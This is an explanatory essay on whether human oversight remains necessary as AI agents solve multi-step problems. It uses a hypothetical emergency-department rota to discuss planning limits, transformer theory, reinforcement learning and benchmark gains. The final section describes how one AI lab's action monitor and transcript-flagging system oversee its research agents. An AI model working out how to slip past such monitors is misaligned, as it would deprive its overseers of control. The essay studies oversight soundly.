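# Whether a human in the loop remains necessary when AI systems solve problems in many steps

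## What a human in the loop does and what multi-step problem solving requires

A human in the loop is a person whose decision or approval an automated system needs to complete a step or a job. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or redirect it. Both terms come from the control of machines such as aircraft and weapons. People now also use them when discussing office work, medicine and research, because AI systems have begun to do jobs in these fields that involve many steps, such as reading files, running calculations, writing programs and acting on the results. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about whether a person must still set the problem, approve the system's intermediate steps and check the result.

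In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives an AI system an ordinary instruction, "reduce waiting times in the emergency department". The system can read patient records and staff rotas, simulate changes and send a new rota to the scheduling software. Most of what people dispute about human oversight arises in the steps between that instruction and a changed rota.

### In the loop and on the loop

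*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a "human in the loop" and those without. The loop was a real circuit in which a sensor measured the state of a machine, a controller computed a correction, an actuator applied it, and the sensor measured again. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an early drawing by Thomas Sheridan and co-workers in which the circuit also passes through a person, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

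According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the term "human in the loop" has since come to combine three traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who keeps an automated system from doing unintended harm. In work on autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning, it is someone whose labels and corrections help to train the model. A pilot has to know what the autopilot is doing, and a weapons operator has to be free to refuse. Someone who labels images needs neither, and Wilson and colleagues point out that learning loops were not designed to provide oversight. A hospital manager who clicks "approve" on an AI system's proposal may be doing all three jobs at once.

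*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most exact version of the distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but they could prevent, modify or override it. The paper calls the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. An older scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. If the new rota needs the charge nurse's approval and she is busy with a cardiac arrest, it does not take effect. If it takes effect in ten minutes unless she objects, the department starts using it without anyone having looked at it.

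Under this definition, a compulsory signature counts as a gate even if the signer never reads the page, because the definition specifies a person's place in the process but not how closely they must pay attention. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on robotic weapons, is stricter. It defines on-the-loop weapons as those that an operator can override, but groups them with fully autonomous weapons when the supervision is very limited.

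Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process is meant. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. He concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the vocabulary and require meaningful human control instead. Baum and Laux keep the vocabulary and apply it to one process at a time. The vehicle in their example needs confirmation to change lanes (a gate), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person may have set the braking thresholds beforehand. They call setting limits in advance anticipatory oversight. Their solution seems good enough for most purposes, provided that people name the process, as in "in the loop for rota changes".

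### Framing, approving and checking

A person can do three separate jobs for the hospital's system. Framing the problem means deciding what counts as waiting, whose waiting matters and what the hospital will not give up to shorten it. Approving steps means accepting or refusing individual actions along the way, such as moving two nurses from a ward. Checking the result means comparing what the system delivers with what the hospital wanted.

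Any of these jobs can disappear while another remains. If a software company has tests that catch nearly every fault, its programmers may stop reading the code line by line, but someone must still decide what the program is for. A participant in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expects AI to handle much of the routine work of assurance while people continue to define the product. Another participant works on defence surveillance in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so human approval will remain necessary there however capable the system becomes. These accounts describe practitioners' expectations and circumstances rather than measured capabilities, but they show why the question of whether a given system still needs a human has no single answer.

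For now, people remain closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. Of these systems, 68% run for at most ten steps before human intervention, and 74% rely primarily on human evaluation.

### From transformer to agent

Most of the systems in dispute are built on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. A language model of this type takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). After "the patient waited four", the token "hours" has a high probability, "minutes" a lower one and "giraffes" almost none. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of prose or a short program takes several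 hundred such rounds.

*Transformers* (Millière, 2025) explains attention, the network's distinctive part. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It first compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and turns the scores into weights. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights. In "the patient left before the doctor saw him", the representation of "him" can draw heavily on "patient", no matter how many words separate them. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, a task in which both the input and the desired form of output are given.

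A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as commands. In the hospital, the model writes a plan and then a database query. The surrounding program runs the query and appends the answer to the text. The model then predicts from this longer text, and may write a further step or correct the plan. Planning, acting, observing and revising are therefore the same computation, repeated as the text grows. Larger agents divide the work. Mitchell and colleagues describe pipelines with separate model-driven planners, executors and evaluators.

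Wilson and colleagues object that software which takes in information and issues a decision has no feedback path, so a person who reviews its decisions is not in a loop. An agent that changes a rota and then reads next week's waiting times does have one, which restores some of the word's old meaning. Their other objection, that "human in the loop" does not specify what the person does, still applies to agents.

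### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Whether an agent can do a job without a person depends heavily on how much of the problem is settled before it starts. The classic account is by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, called a problem well structured to the extent that it has these marks:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
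2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. It can represent whatever it may learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, its model of what actions do is completely accurate.
6. All this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Proving a theorem in formal logic comes close, since a proof checker supplies the test. Designing a house does not come close, because the architect begins with a budget and a few wishes, and most of the requirements emerge during the work. For example, thinking about the heating leads the architect to consider the climate, and then the walls. The hospital's instruction lacks the first mark because it contains no test of success, and the fifth because nobody can predict exactly how staff and patients will respond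 to a new rota.

Simon saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that the world mostly presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. He granted that much of the effort goes into this preparation, which continues throughout the job. He quoted an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments settling the final details. Each department had a fairly clear task, but the requirements for the whole ship kept changing and conflicting. At the hospital, then, a manager who frames the problem on Monday and comes back on Friday will have missed some of the framing.

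He thought machines could do this too. His proposed mechanism alternates between solving a small, clear problem and bringing in new information that changes the problem. He described a robot that compares the effects of its actions with its predictions and revises its representation to match, which is roughly what an agent does with the output of its tools. He expected that no new kind of mechanism would be needed.

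Rittel and Webber (1973) were more pessimistic than Simon, arguing in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that problems of social policy are "wicked": they have no definitive description, and no objective definition of equity exists by which to judge a solution. This difference matters because a better solver can structure a problem that is ill structured because the relevant knowledge is vast and scattered, but when people want incompatible things, somebody still has to make the choice after the solver lays it out. The emergency department faces both difficulties.

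### Mapping and structuring in the emergency department

In a mapping task, the input and the desired form of output are given, as when translating a text or turning a specification into code. An open-ended problem has no fixed goal, method or test of success, so it needs structuring before it can be solved. Structuring a problem means deciding which goals, constraints, unknowns and tests of success matter and, if Simon is right, deciding again as the work proceeds.

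Long tasks involve both. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a child building a LEGO spaceship, who sets goals, splits the task into parts, checks that pieces hold, and rethinks the design when a wing fails. They compared 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models with 1,346 from people thinking aloud. In both groups, successful reasoning began with identifying the problem's relevant features and constraints.

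In the hospital, mapping includes turning thousands of records into a table of arrival, triage, treatment and departure times, and translating an agreed staffing rule into a rota. Even this work involves small structuring decisions, such as whether a patient who comes by ambulance "arrived" when the vehicle stopped or when a clerk entered the name. The large decisions are whose waiting to reduce, how to measure it and how much worse off other patients may become. Suppose that of every 100 patients, 80 have minor complaints and wait two hours, while 20 are seriously ill and wait five. Plan A opens a fast lane for minor cases, which cuts their wait to one hour but raises the wait for serious cases to six. Plan B moves staff towards the seriously ill, which cuts their wait to three hours but raises the wait for minor cases to two and a quarter.

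| Measure | Now | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 2.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Median wait | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2.25 hours |
| Patients waiting over four hours | 20% | 20% | none |

Plan A has the best mean and median results. Plan B's median result is worse than doing nothing, but it is the only plan that helps the sickest patients. Compiling the table more carefully would not settle which measure should count.

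The same figures illustrate the difference between verification, which checks that a result meets the stated requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements were the right ones. If the hospital asked for a cut of at least 20% in the mean wait, Plan A passes verification with a cut of 23%, which a few lines of code can confirm. Validation involves judging whether the hospital should have asked for that, given that seriously ill patients now wait an hour longer. An agent might well notice this problem and raise it, but someone would still have to decide whether the trade-off was acceptable.

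A person could be involved at several points in this process. Before the agent starts, the head of the department could choose the measure and set limits, such as that no plan may lengthen the wait of the seriously ill. While working, the agent could query records freely but need approval before changing a rota. Afterwards, a clinician could compare the new waits with the old, or monitor them and restore the previous rota if necessary. Or the head of the department could type the seven words and take no further part. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

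There are four competing views on which of these positions people must keep. The first is that transformers map problems but do not structure them, so a person has to frame any open-ended job. The second is that the need for oversight is temporary and will shrink as models and machine checks improve. The third is that a person must answer for the decision, however capable the system becomes. The fourth is that human checking often fails, so a person in the loop may add much less safety than the system's designers suppose.

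## The view that transformers map but do not structure problems

People who hold this view think a person is needed because of how language models learn and compute. A model learns from human writing, most of which starts from a problem somebody has already defined. It might therefore be excellent at turning an emergency department's agreed staffing rule into a rota, but poor at judging what the department should be trying to achieve.

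### What a model learns from text

In the first stage of training, a program shows the network a passage and adjusts it so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a passage x₁, …, x_T, the program tries to reduce

−Σ log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ),

which is large when the network gave the true continuation a low probability. This is a good way to learn mapping tasks. The web has vast numbers of sentences beside their translations, programs beside their descriptions and questions beside their answers, and each provides a definite target.

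Written records capture less of how people structure problems. Suppose the hospital publishes a new policy on waiting times. The document names the measure the hospital chose, but probably doesn't mention the ones its managers rejected, or the discovery a year later that the chosen one was a mistake. A model trained on thousands of such documents learns what policies look like, but gets little evidence about which of them worked.

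*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a February 2026 review by Song, Han and Goodman, reports similar diagnoses. Some of the researchers it cites blame next-token training for favouring statistical patterns over deliberate reasoning. Others point out that people learn by pursuing goals in a world that responds to their actions, while models learn passively from text.

One of the review's examples is the "reversal curse", in which GPT-type models that have learned "A is B" from their training text often fail when a question runs from B to A. BERT, an older transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, does not have this fault. Researchers therefore usually attribute the fault to one-directional training, and they try to repair it by adding reversed sentences to the training data. The example supports the view by showing that training can leave gaps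 no person would have, but it also suggests that different training can fill them.

The review also notes that models do badly on mathematical word problems that are faulty or have no solution. Handling such problems is closer to structuring, because the solver has to notice that something is wrong with the question.

### Kambhampati's position

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has developed one of the most detailed versions of the argument. In *Position*, a 2024 conference paper, he, Valmeekam and colleagues claim that language models cannot plan, or verify plans, by themselves. Planning in their sense requires knowing which actions exist and what each one needs and changes. It also requires assembling those actions into a sequence in which no step spoils another. They grant that models have much of the knowledge but deny that models can assemble the sequence. At the hospital,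 a model could list every standard way to shorten a queue, yet fail to notice that moving two nurses at noon leaves the resuscitation room short-staffed at one o'clock.

Kambhampati and his co-authors take their main evidence from Blocks World, a puzzle in which the solver must stack blocks in a required arrangement. Given no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. They then disguised the names of the actions and objects without changing the logic, which makes no difference to ordinary planning software. GPT-4 solved one of the disguised problems and Claude 3 Opus solved none. They conclude that the models were retrieving approximate matches from memory. A fall from 356 to zero is hard to explain as the difficulty that people also have in reasoning about unfamiliar material.

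They found that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. In one experiment, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had produced and moved on to wrong ones. Checking is often easier than solving for a program that computes both, but they argue that this is irrelevant to a system that retrieves both.

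However, Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, in which a model only translates problems into a formal language for other software to solve, and citing them in support of that view is a misreading. They regard models as broad but unreliable sources of knowledge that can suggest plans, help describe a domain and fill gaps in a user's request.

His alternative is a design called LLM-Modulo. Applied to the hospital, it would work like this:

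1. The head of the department completes the problem statement, with help from the model.
2. The model proposes a rota.
3. The model translates the rota into whatever formats the checking programs need.
4. The checking programs, called critics, examine it. "Hard" critics test correctness, for example whether any nurse is in two places at once. "Soft" critics assess matters such as style and preference, and may themselves be language models.
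5. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may say only that the rota failed, list every fault or suggest a repair. The model then proposes another rota.
6. When all the hard critics accept a rota, the system releases it.

The hard critics provide the guarantee, because any plan that the loop outputs has passed their tests, although the model may never propose a plan that passes. With this loop, GPT-4 reached 82% in Blocks World within 15 rounds and 70% on a logistics puzzle, but only about 10% when the researchers disguised the names in Blocks World. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time with the best prompting methods. The loop raised this about sixfold, but most plans still failed.

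The design involves people at two points. An expert corrects the description of actions and their effects on which the critics rely, which happens once per domain, and a user completes the specification for each problem. The researchers deliberately leave people out of the cycle of proposal and criticism, partly because taking part would require too much of people's time.

Their other reason is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his questioners. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argues that someone who knows the right answer can steer a model towards it without meaning to, in which case the person deserves the credit for the result. If the person does not know the answer, it is unclear how useful the prompting is. This is a serious problem for the common practice of asking a model for changes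 until the result looks right. A manager who revises a rota this way has tested it only against her own judgement, however many rounds it took.

### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

The best-known evidence that models match patterns instead of working problems out comes from an earlier study by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023). *Faith and Fate* tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The logic puzzles were versions of a riddle that asks who owns a zebra, given clues about the residents of five houses. According to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025), GPT-4 always solved the puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, solved it only 10% of the time with four of each,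 and never solved the full version.

The researchers broke each calculation into a graph of intermediate results. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes down 3, carries 6, works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which makes the answer 343. Models tended to succeed when their training data contained large parts of a problem's graph. They often got the first and last digits of a product right but the middle digits wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn a shortcut for it, but the middle digits require the whole procedure.

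Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, after which it was nearly perfect on new problems of the kinds it had practised. Quanta reports that it had practised multiplying pairs of three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers by four-digit ones, but got only 2% right when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one. The researchers also tried teaching it the written method step by step, but it again failed on larger problems. Training it long after its accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked ones, did not improve its results on unfamiliar sizes.

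In *Faith and fate*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Dziri (2023) adds that showing GPT-4 a few worked examples raised its score on three-digit multiplication from 59% to 92%, but its score on the hardest problems stayed near zero.

All this is now out of date. Developers have since trained "reasoning" models to write long workings before they answer, and agents can hand arithmetic to a calculator or a short program. Better ways of representing numbers also help. Quanta describes how Tom Goldstein and colleagues added information about each digit's position. A model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the change.

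Song and colleagues report that even the first reasoning models still had trouble with counting. They also cite a 2025 study by Shojaee and others in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, though Lawsen replied that flaws in the experiment may have unfairly lowered their scores. The newest models named in the review's main text are o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025, so the review is a useful catalogue of weaknesses but a poor guide to how often current agents show them. Multiplication errors don't call for a person in the loop, because a calculator can check the product.

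### What one pass through the network can compute

A more general argument is based on the limited computation a transformer does before it produces a token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and a token's information passes through each layer once, so a harder question does not get more layers. Kambhampati and his co-authors make the same point informally when they say that a system which takes constant time to produce its next token cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own.

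Suppose five patients occupy five beds and the staff move them around many times. The task is to work out from the ordered list of moves who ends up in bed three. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so a person with a pencil could keep track of them indefinitely. A transformer that must answer immediately has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. It could merge neighbouring moves in pairs, then merge the results, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves and twenty for about a million, so in principle a deep network could handle any list a hospital would produce. But a long enough list would require more rounds than the network has layers.

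Computer scientists make this precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that transformers without written workings stay inside this class, given realistic limits on numerical precision. Most specialists believe that tracking the beds and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network are both outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

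Other proofs avoid such assumptions. Quanta describes work by Binghui Peng and colleagues on questions that combine facts, such as when Chopin's father was born. They first proved that a one-layer transformer cannot answer all such questions if it is too small for the range of facts involved. In December 2024, they proved that multilayer transformers also fail on certain complicated tasks of this type. Peng says that larger models can solve harder problems, but that someone can always make the problems larger too.

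### Why writing out the steps helps

The bed problem becomes easy if the model can write while it works. It writes the new arrangement after the first move, reads that back, applies the second move, and continues down the list. Each step needs only a small computation, and the text serves as memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested a similar task of composing rearrangements. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities.

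*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power a transformer gains by writing intermediate steps depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the beds |
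| Any fixed power of n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof behind the last two rows shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for an idealised form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that extends it to the form real models use, provided the number of steps is unlimited.

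Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a model processing N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs roughly N² · d operations, and therefore cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more. They measured a small Llama model, which performed 109 billion operations on every 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or a small equation. They conclude that agents must fail on sufficiently complex tasks, and that one agent cannot in general check another's work on such tasks.

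The measurement is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for a model that writes out its steps. The limit applies to each token, and the model makes one pass per token, so the total computation grows with the length of the answer. Sikka and Sikka intuitively doubt that reasoning models escape the problem, partly because the basic operation remains the same, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that repeating this operation is enough. Sikka and Sikka also argue that such models may write far fewer tokens than many tasks require. This is a constraint, but it depends on budgets and engineering.

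Their examples are also weaker than they look. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ steps. But a prompt that contains both matrices must list 2n² numbers, so its length N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. For checking, they ask how an agent could confirm that a salesperson's route through 20 cities is the shortest, and calculate that comparing it with every alternative means examining about 10¹⁷ routes. A person who checked one route per second would need three billion years. But a standard algorithm that builds up the best route from smaller ones takes around n² · 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. A computer can do that quickly, and an agent could write the program. With enough cities, the problem does become intractable for agents and people alike.

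Sikka and Sikka accept that several models together can do more than one, and mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. Their formal theorem relies on a classic result that, for any time limit, some problems take longer to solve. Mathematicians prove this with a "diagonal" argument, in which they construct a problem that no program can solve within the limit. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that such results need careful interpretation before anyone draws practical conclusions. A proof that a model fails on some inputs does not show how often users will send those inputs.

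The reply that models can write out intermediate steps has its own limits. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once. More importantly, the proofs show that suitable network settings exist, but not that training will find them. Haotian Ye, who worked on an early proof of this kind, gave Quanta the same warning. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between theory and trained models a central challenge for the field. Kambhampati and his co-authors found that asking for step-by-step reasoning did little to improve planning in the models they tested, although in theory it should have helped.

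Both sides of this debate also discuss problems with definite answers. The theorems are about whether a transformer can compute a function that somebody has already chosen. They cannot show whether a model can decide whose waiting time the hospital should reduce.

### From a limit on models to a need for people

Calling a transformer a mapping does not settle whether it can structure problems. Mathematically, a language model maps a string of tokens to another token, but every computer program also maps inputs to outputs, and so does a manager who reads a pile of complaints and writes a brief for the rota team. If structuring a problem means producing a better description from a worse one, it is also a mapping.

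The claim therefore has to rest on models' training data. Kambhampati and his co-authors see no reason to expect a model's criticisms to be relevant unless it was trained on corrections as well as correct answers. They accept that developers could in principle train models to verify plans, though without a guarantee. The same reasoning applies to structuring, since a developer could collect examples of problems that people framed badly, along with what happened next, and train a model on them.

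Such examples would be expensive, which I think is the best argument for the view. A calculator can check a multiplication in a microsecond, but it may take a year to find out whether a waiting-time policy used the right measure, and the staff may still disagree about it. Training has the least feedback to use where success is slow to appear and people dispute what counts as success. This is a reason to expect slower progress on structuring problems than on mathematics or programming, but it does not show that progress will stop. Experiments are needed to determine how well current systems formulate problems.

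Missing information is a separate difficulty. The charge nurse may know, for example, that the last fast lane failed because the X-ray room closed at six, even if nobody wrote this down. An agent would have to ask her to find this out, and so would a human consultant. Her knowledge is a good reason to consult her before the work starts, but a weak reason to make her approve every step afterwards.

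Even where a model has a limit, a person may not be the best remedy. A calculator fixes the multiplication, written steps fix the bed problem, and a planning checker catches the faulty plans in Blocks World. Kambhampati's own design takes people out of the cycle of proposal and criticism, even though he thinks models cannot plan. People still have to make sure that the specification expresses what the user wants and that the critics' description of the domain is accurate.

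These jobs matter because the guarantee in LLM-Modulo is only as good as that description. If the description of the emergency department omits the ambulance bay, every critic could accept a rota that leaves the bay unstaffed, and the rota would pass verification but fail validation. Kambhampati and his co-authors give this work to experts and users, with help from the model, but they do not test whether a person has to do it. In their travel-planning study, the model listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision. Choosing the tests of success is part of structuring a problem, so this is slight evidence against the simple version of the view. An agent could also do part of the expert's work by comparing its predictions with what happens, as Simon's robot did.

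In practice, people often make the broader decisions. Tom's Hardware describes a chip-design project in which a further 0.9% improvement on a heavily studied set of benchmarks took 18 days. Karandikar, a computer architecture researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that people supplied new ideas and guided the model, which did much of the detailed development. He also saw a first sign that models can design genuinely new logic. The project fits the view, but one team's successful division of labour does not show whether the model could have supplied the ideas.

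The view still had defenders in 2026, some more confident than others. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute says that researchers have basically found the limits of transformers, and that what looks like reasoning is still next-token prediction. That description is accurate, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how much computation repeated next-token prediction can perform. Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the review, is more cautious. He told Live Science that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every reasoning failure, and that human-level reasoning may need new architectures, better models of the world and more interaction with it. These are all changes to the AI system. Nanni comes closer to asking for human involvement when he says that we should rely less on AI to check AI, though he admits that this is hard because the tools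 are so convenient.

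## The view that the need for oversight is temporary

Someone can accept most of the case against transformers and still expect people to leave the loop. On this view, each weakness belongs to a particular model trained in a particular way, and a later model may not share it. The emergency department would first stop requiring approval for every change to the rota, then stop checking results that software can check, and perhaps one day let the system propose the department's goals.

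*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies this reasoning to AI research. The company expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it once Claude writes it as well as they do. Once Claude can run experiments, people only have to choose which ones are worth running. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. It suggests that models may eventually acquire this judgement, as they have other abilities they once lacked, but admits that today's training methods may not be able to produce it.

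### Learning from results instead of examples

The main technical reason to expect improvement is that developers now train models with reinforcement learning as well as training them to imitate text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for succeeding. This is simplest when a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer, code that must pass tests, or a rota that must obey fixed rules.

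Suppose the rules are that no nurse works two shifts in a row and that the resuscitation room always has two nurses. The model writes eight attempts, each with its working, and two of the rotas pass. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common method, it then adjusts the network to increase the sum, over all eight attempts, of

(R − R̄) · log P(attempt),

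where R is an attempt's reward, R̄ is the average and P is the probability that the model gave to that attempt. For the two successes R − R̄ is 0.75, so the model becomes more likely to write something similar. For the six failures it is −0.25, so the model becomes less likely to repeat them. The program does this for many thousands of problems.

A model can learn ways of planning and backtracking that were not in its examples. If its successful attempts at a rota are often ones in which it placed the scarcest nurses first, or noticed a clash on Thursday and went back to change Tuesday, training makes those habits more common. This partly answers the complaint that written records leave out rejected drafts, because the model now produces its own drafts and gets a signal about which ones failed.

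*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, draws a similar contrast. Reinforcement learning improves a whole course of action, so an agent can learn when to gather information, when to act and how to recover from errors. An agent that only copies expert demonstrations is vulnerable because a small mistake can put it in a situation the experts never encountered.

The method needs some successes to learn from. If all eight rotas fail, each one scores the average and the model learns nothing. Rare successes can be enough, since a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64. But Xu notes that in workplaces rewards are often sparse or late, trial runs are expensive, and safety limits how freely an agent can explore. A hospital cannot try 64 ways of running its emergency department to see which is best. Reinforcement learning is most effective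 where the environment and the possible actions are well defined, so it is more likely to improve rotas than judgements about whose waiting matters most.

### Limits that fell

People who think oversight is temporary also point to how quickly models have passed tests that once seemed far beyond them. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes an annual index of AI progress, finds that models now score near the maximum within months on tests designed to stay hard for years. The first two tests in this table come from the ARC Prize Foundation and the research organisation Epoch AI, and the figures for the other two are from Anthropic.

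| Test | Task | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data | About 20% (2024) | Close to 100% fifteen months later |
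| SWE-bench | Fix a real bug so that the software passes its tests | Low single digits | Close to 100% two years later |

ARC-AGI-2 is particularly relevant to the claim that models retrieve approximate matches from memory, because its puzzles have unfamiliar rules, chosen to make memorisation less useful.

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because the early score was on the original 50 problems and the later one, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI released the corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The correction makes little difference to the comparison, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the models got all of those wrong, excluding them would have raised the early score only from 5% to about 9%.

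SWE-bench is weaker evidence. OpenAI audited a widely used version in February 2026 and found that models had seen some of the problems during training. It also closely examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests.

These results are a good reason to distrust claims that transformers will never do some task. But all four tests give the model a task and a way to recognise success, which are also the conditions that suit reinforcement learning. The limits that models have visibly overcome are therefore mostly those that were easiest to train against, and one cannot assume the trend extends to problems that lack a test. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which the solver has to discover the goal, is more relevant to such problems. A high score also does not remove the need for checking, since a system that gets 92.5% of its weekly rotas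 right would still produce a bad one about every thirteen weeks.

### What the laboratories have handed over

The best evidence on less tidy work comes from AI companies, which use their own models for research. Anthropic classes some of its engineers' tasks as open-ended, meaning they have no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. Claude had to work out what was wrong, which is part of structuring a problem, but it didn't have to choose the goal, because everyone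 already agreed that the jobs should stop crashing.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open research question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

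Another of Anthropic's experiments tested judgement more directly. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. But the experiment suggests a way to get more feedback on judgement, because a finished session contains evidence about which directions were worth taking. The method works best when results arrive within hours, unlike those of a waiting-time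 policy.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the model does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this level accounted for less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 (Claude does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at AL5. The increase at AL4 therefore reflects people moving from closely directing Claude to supervising it.

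Anthropic's supervision of its agents is mostly automatic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reached a person. In Baum and Laux's terms, Anthropic has a machine-operated gate on every action.

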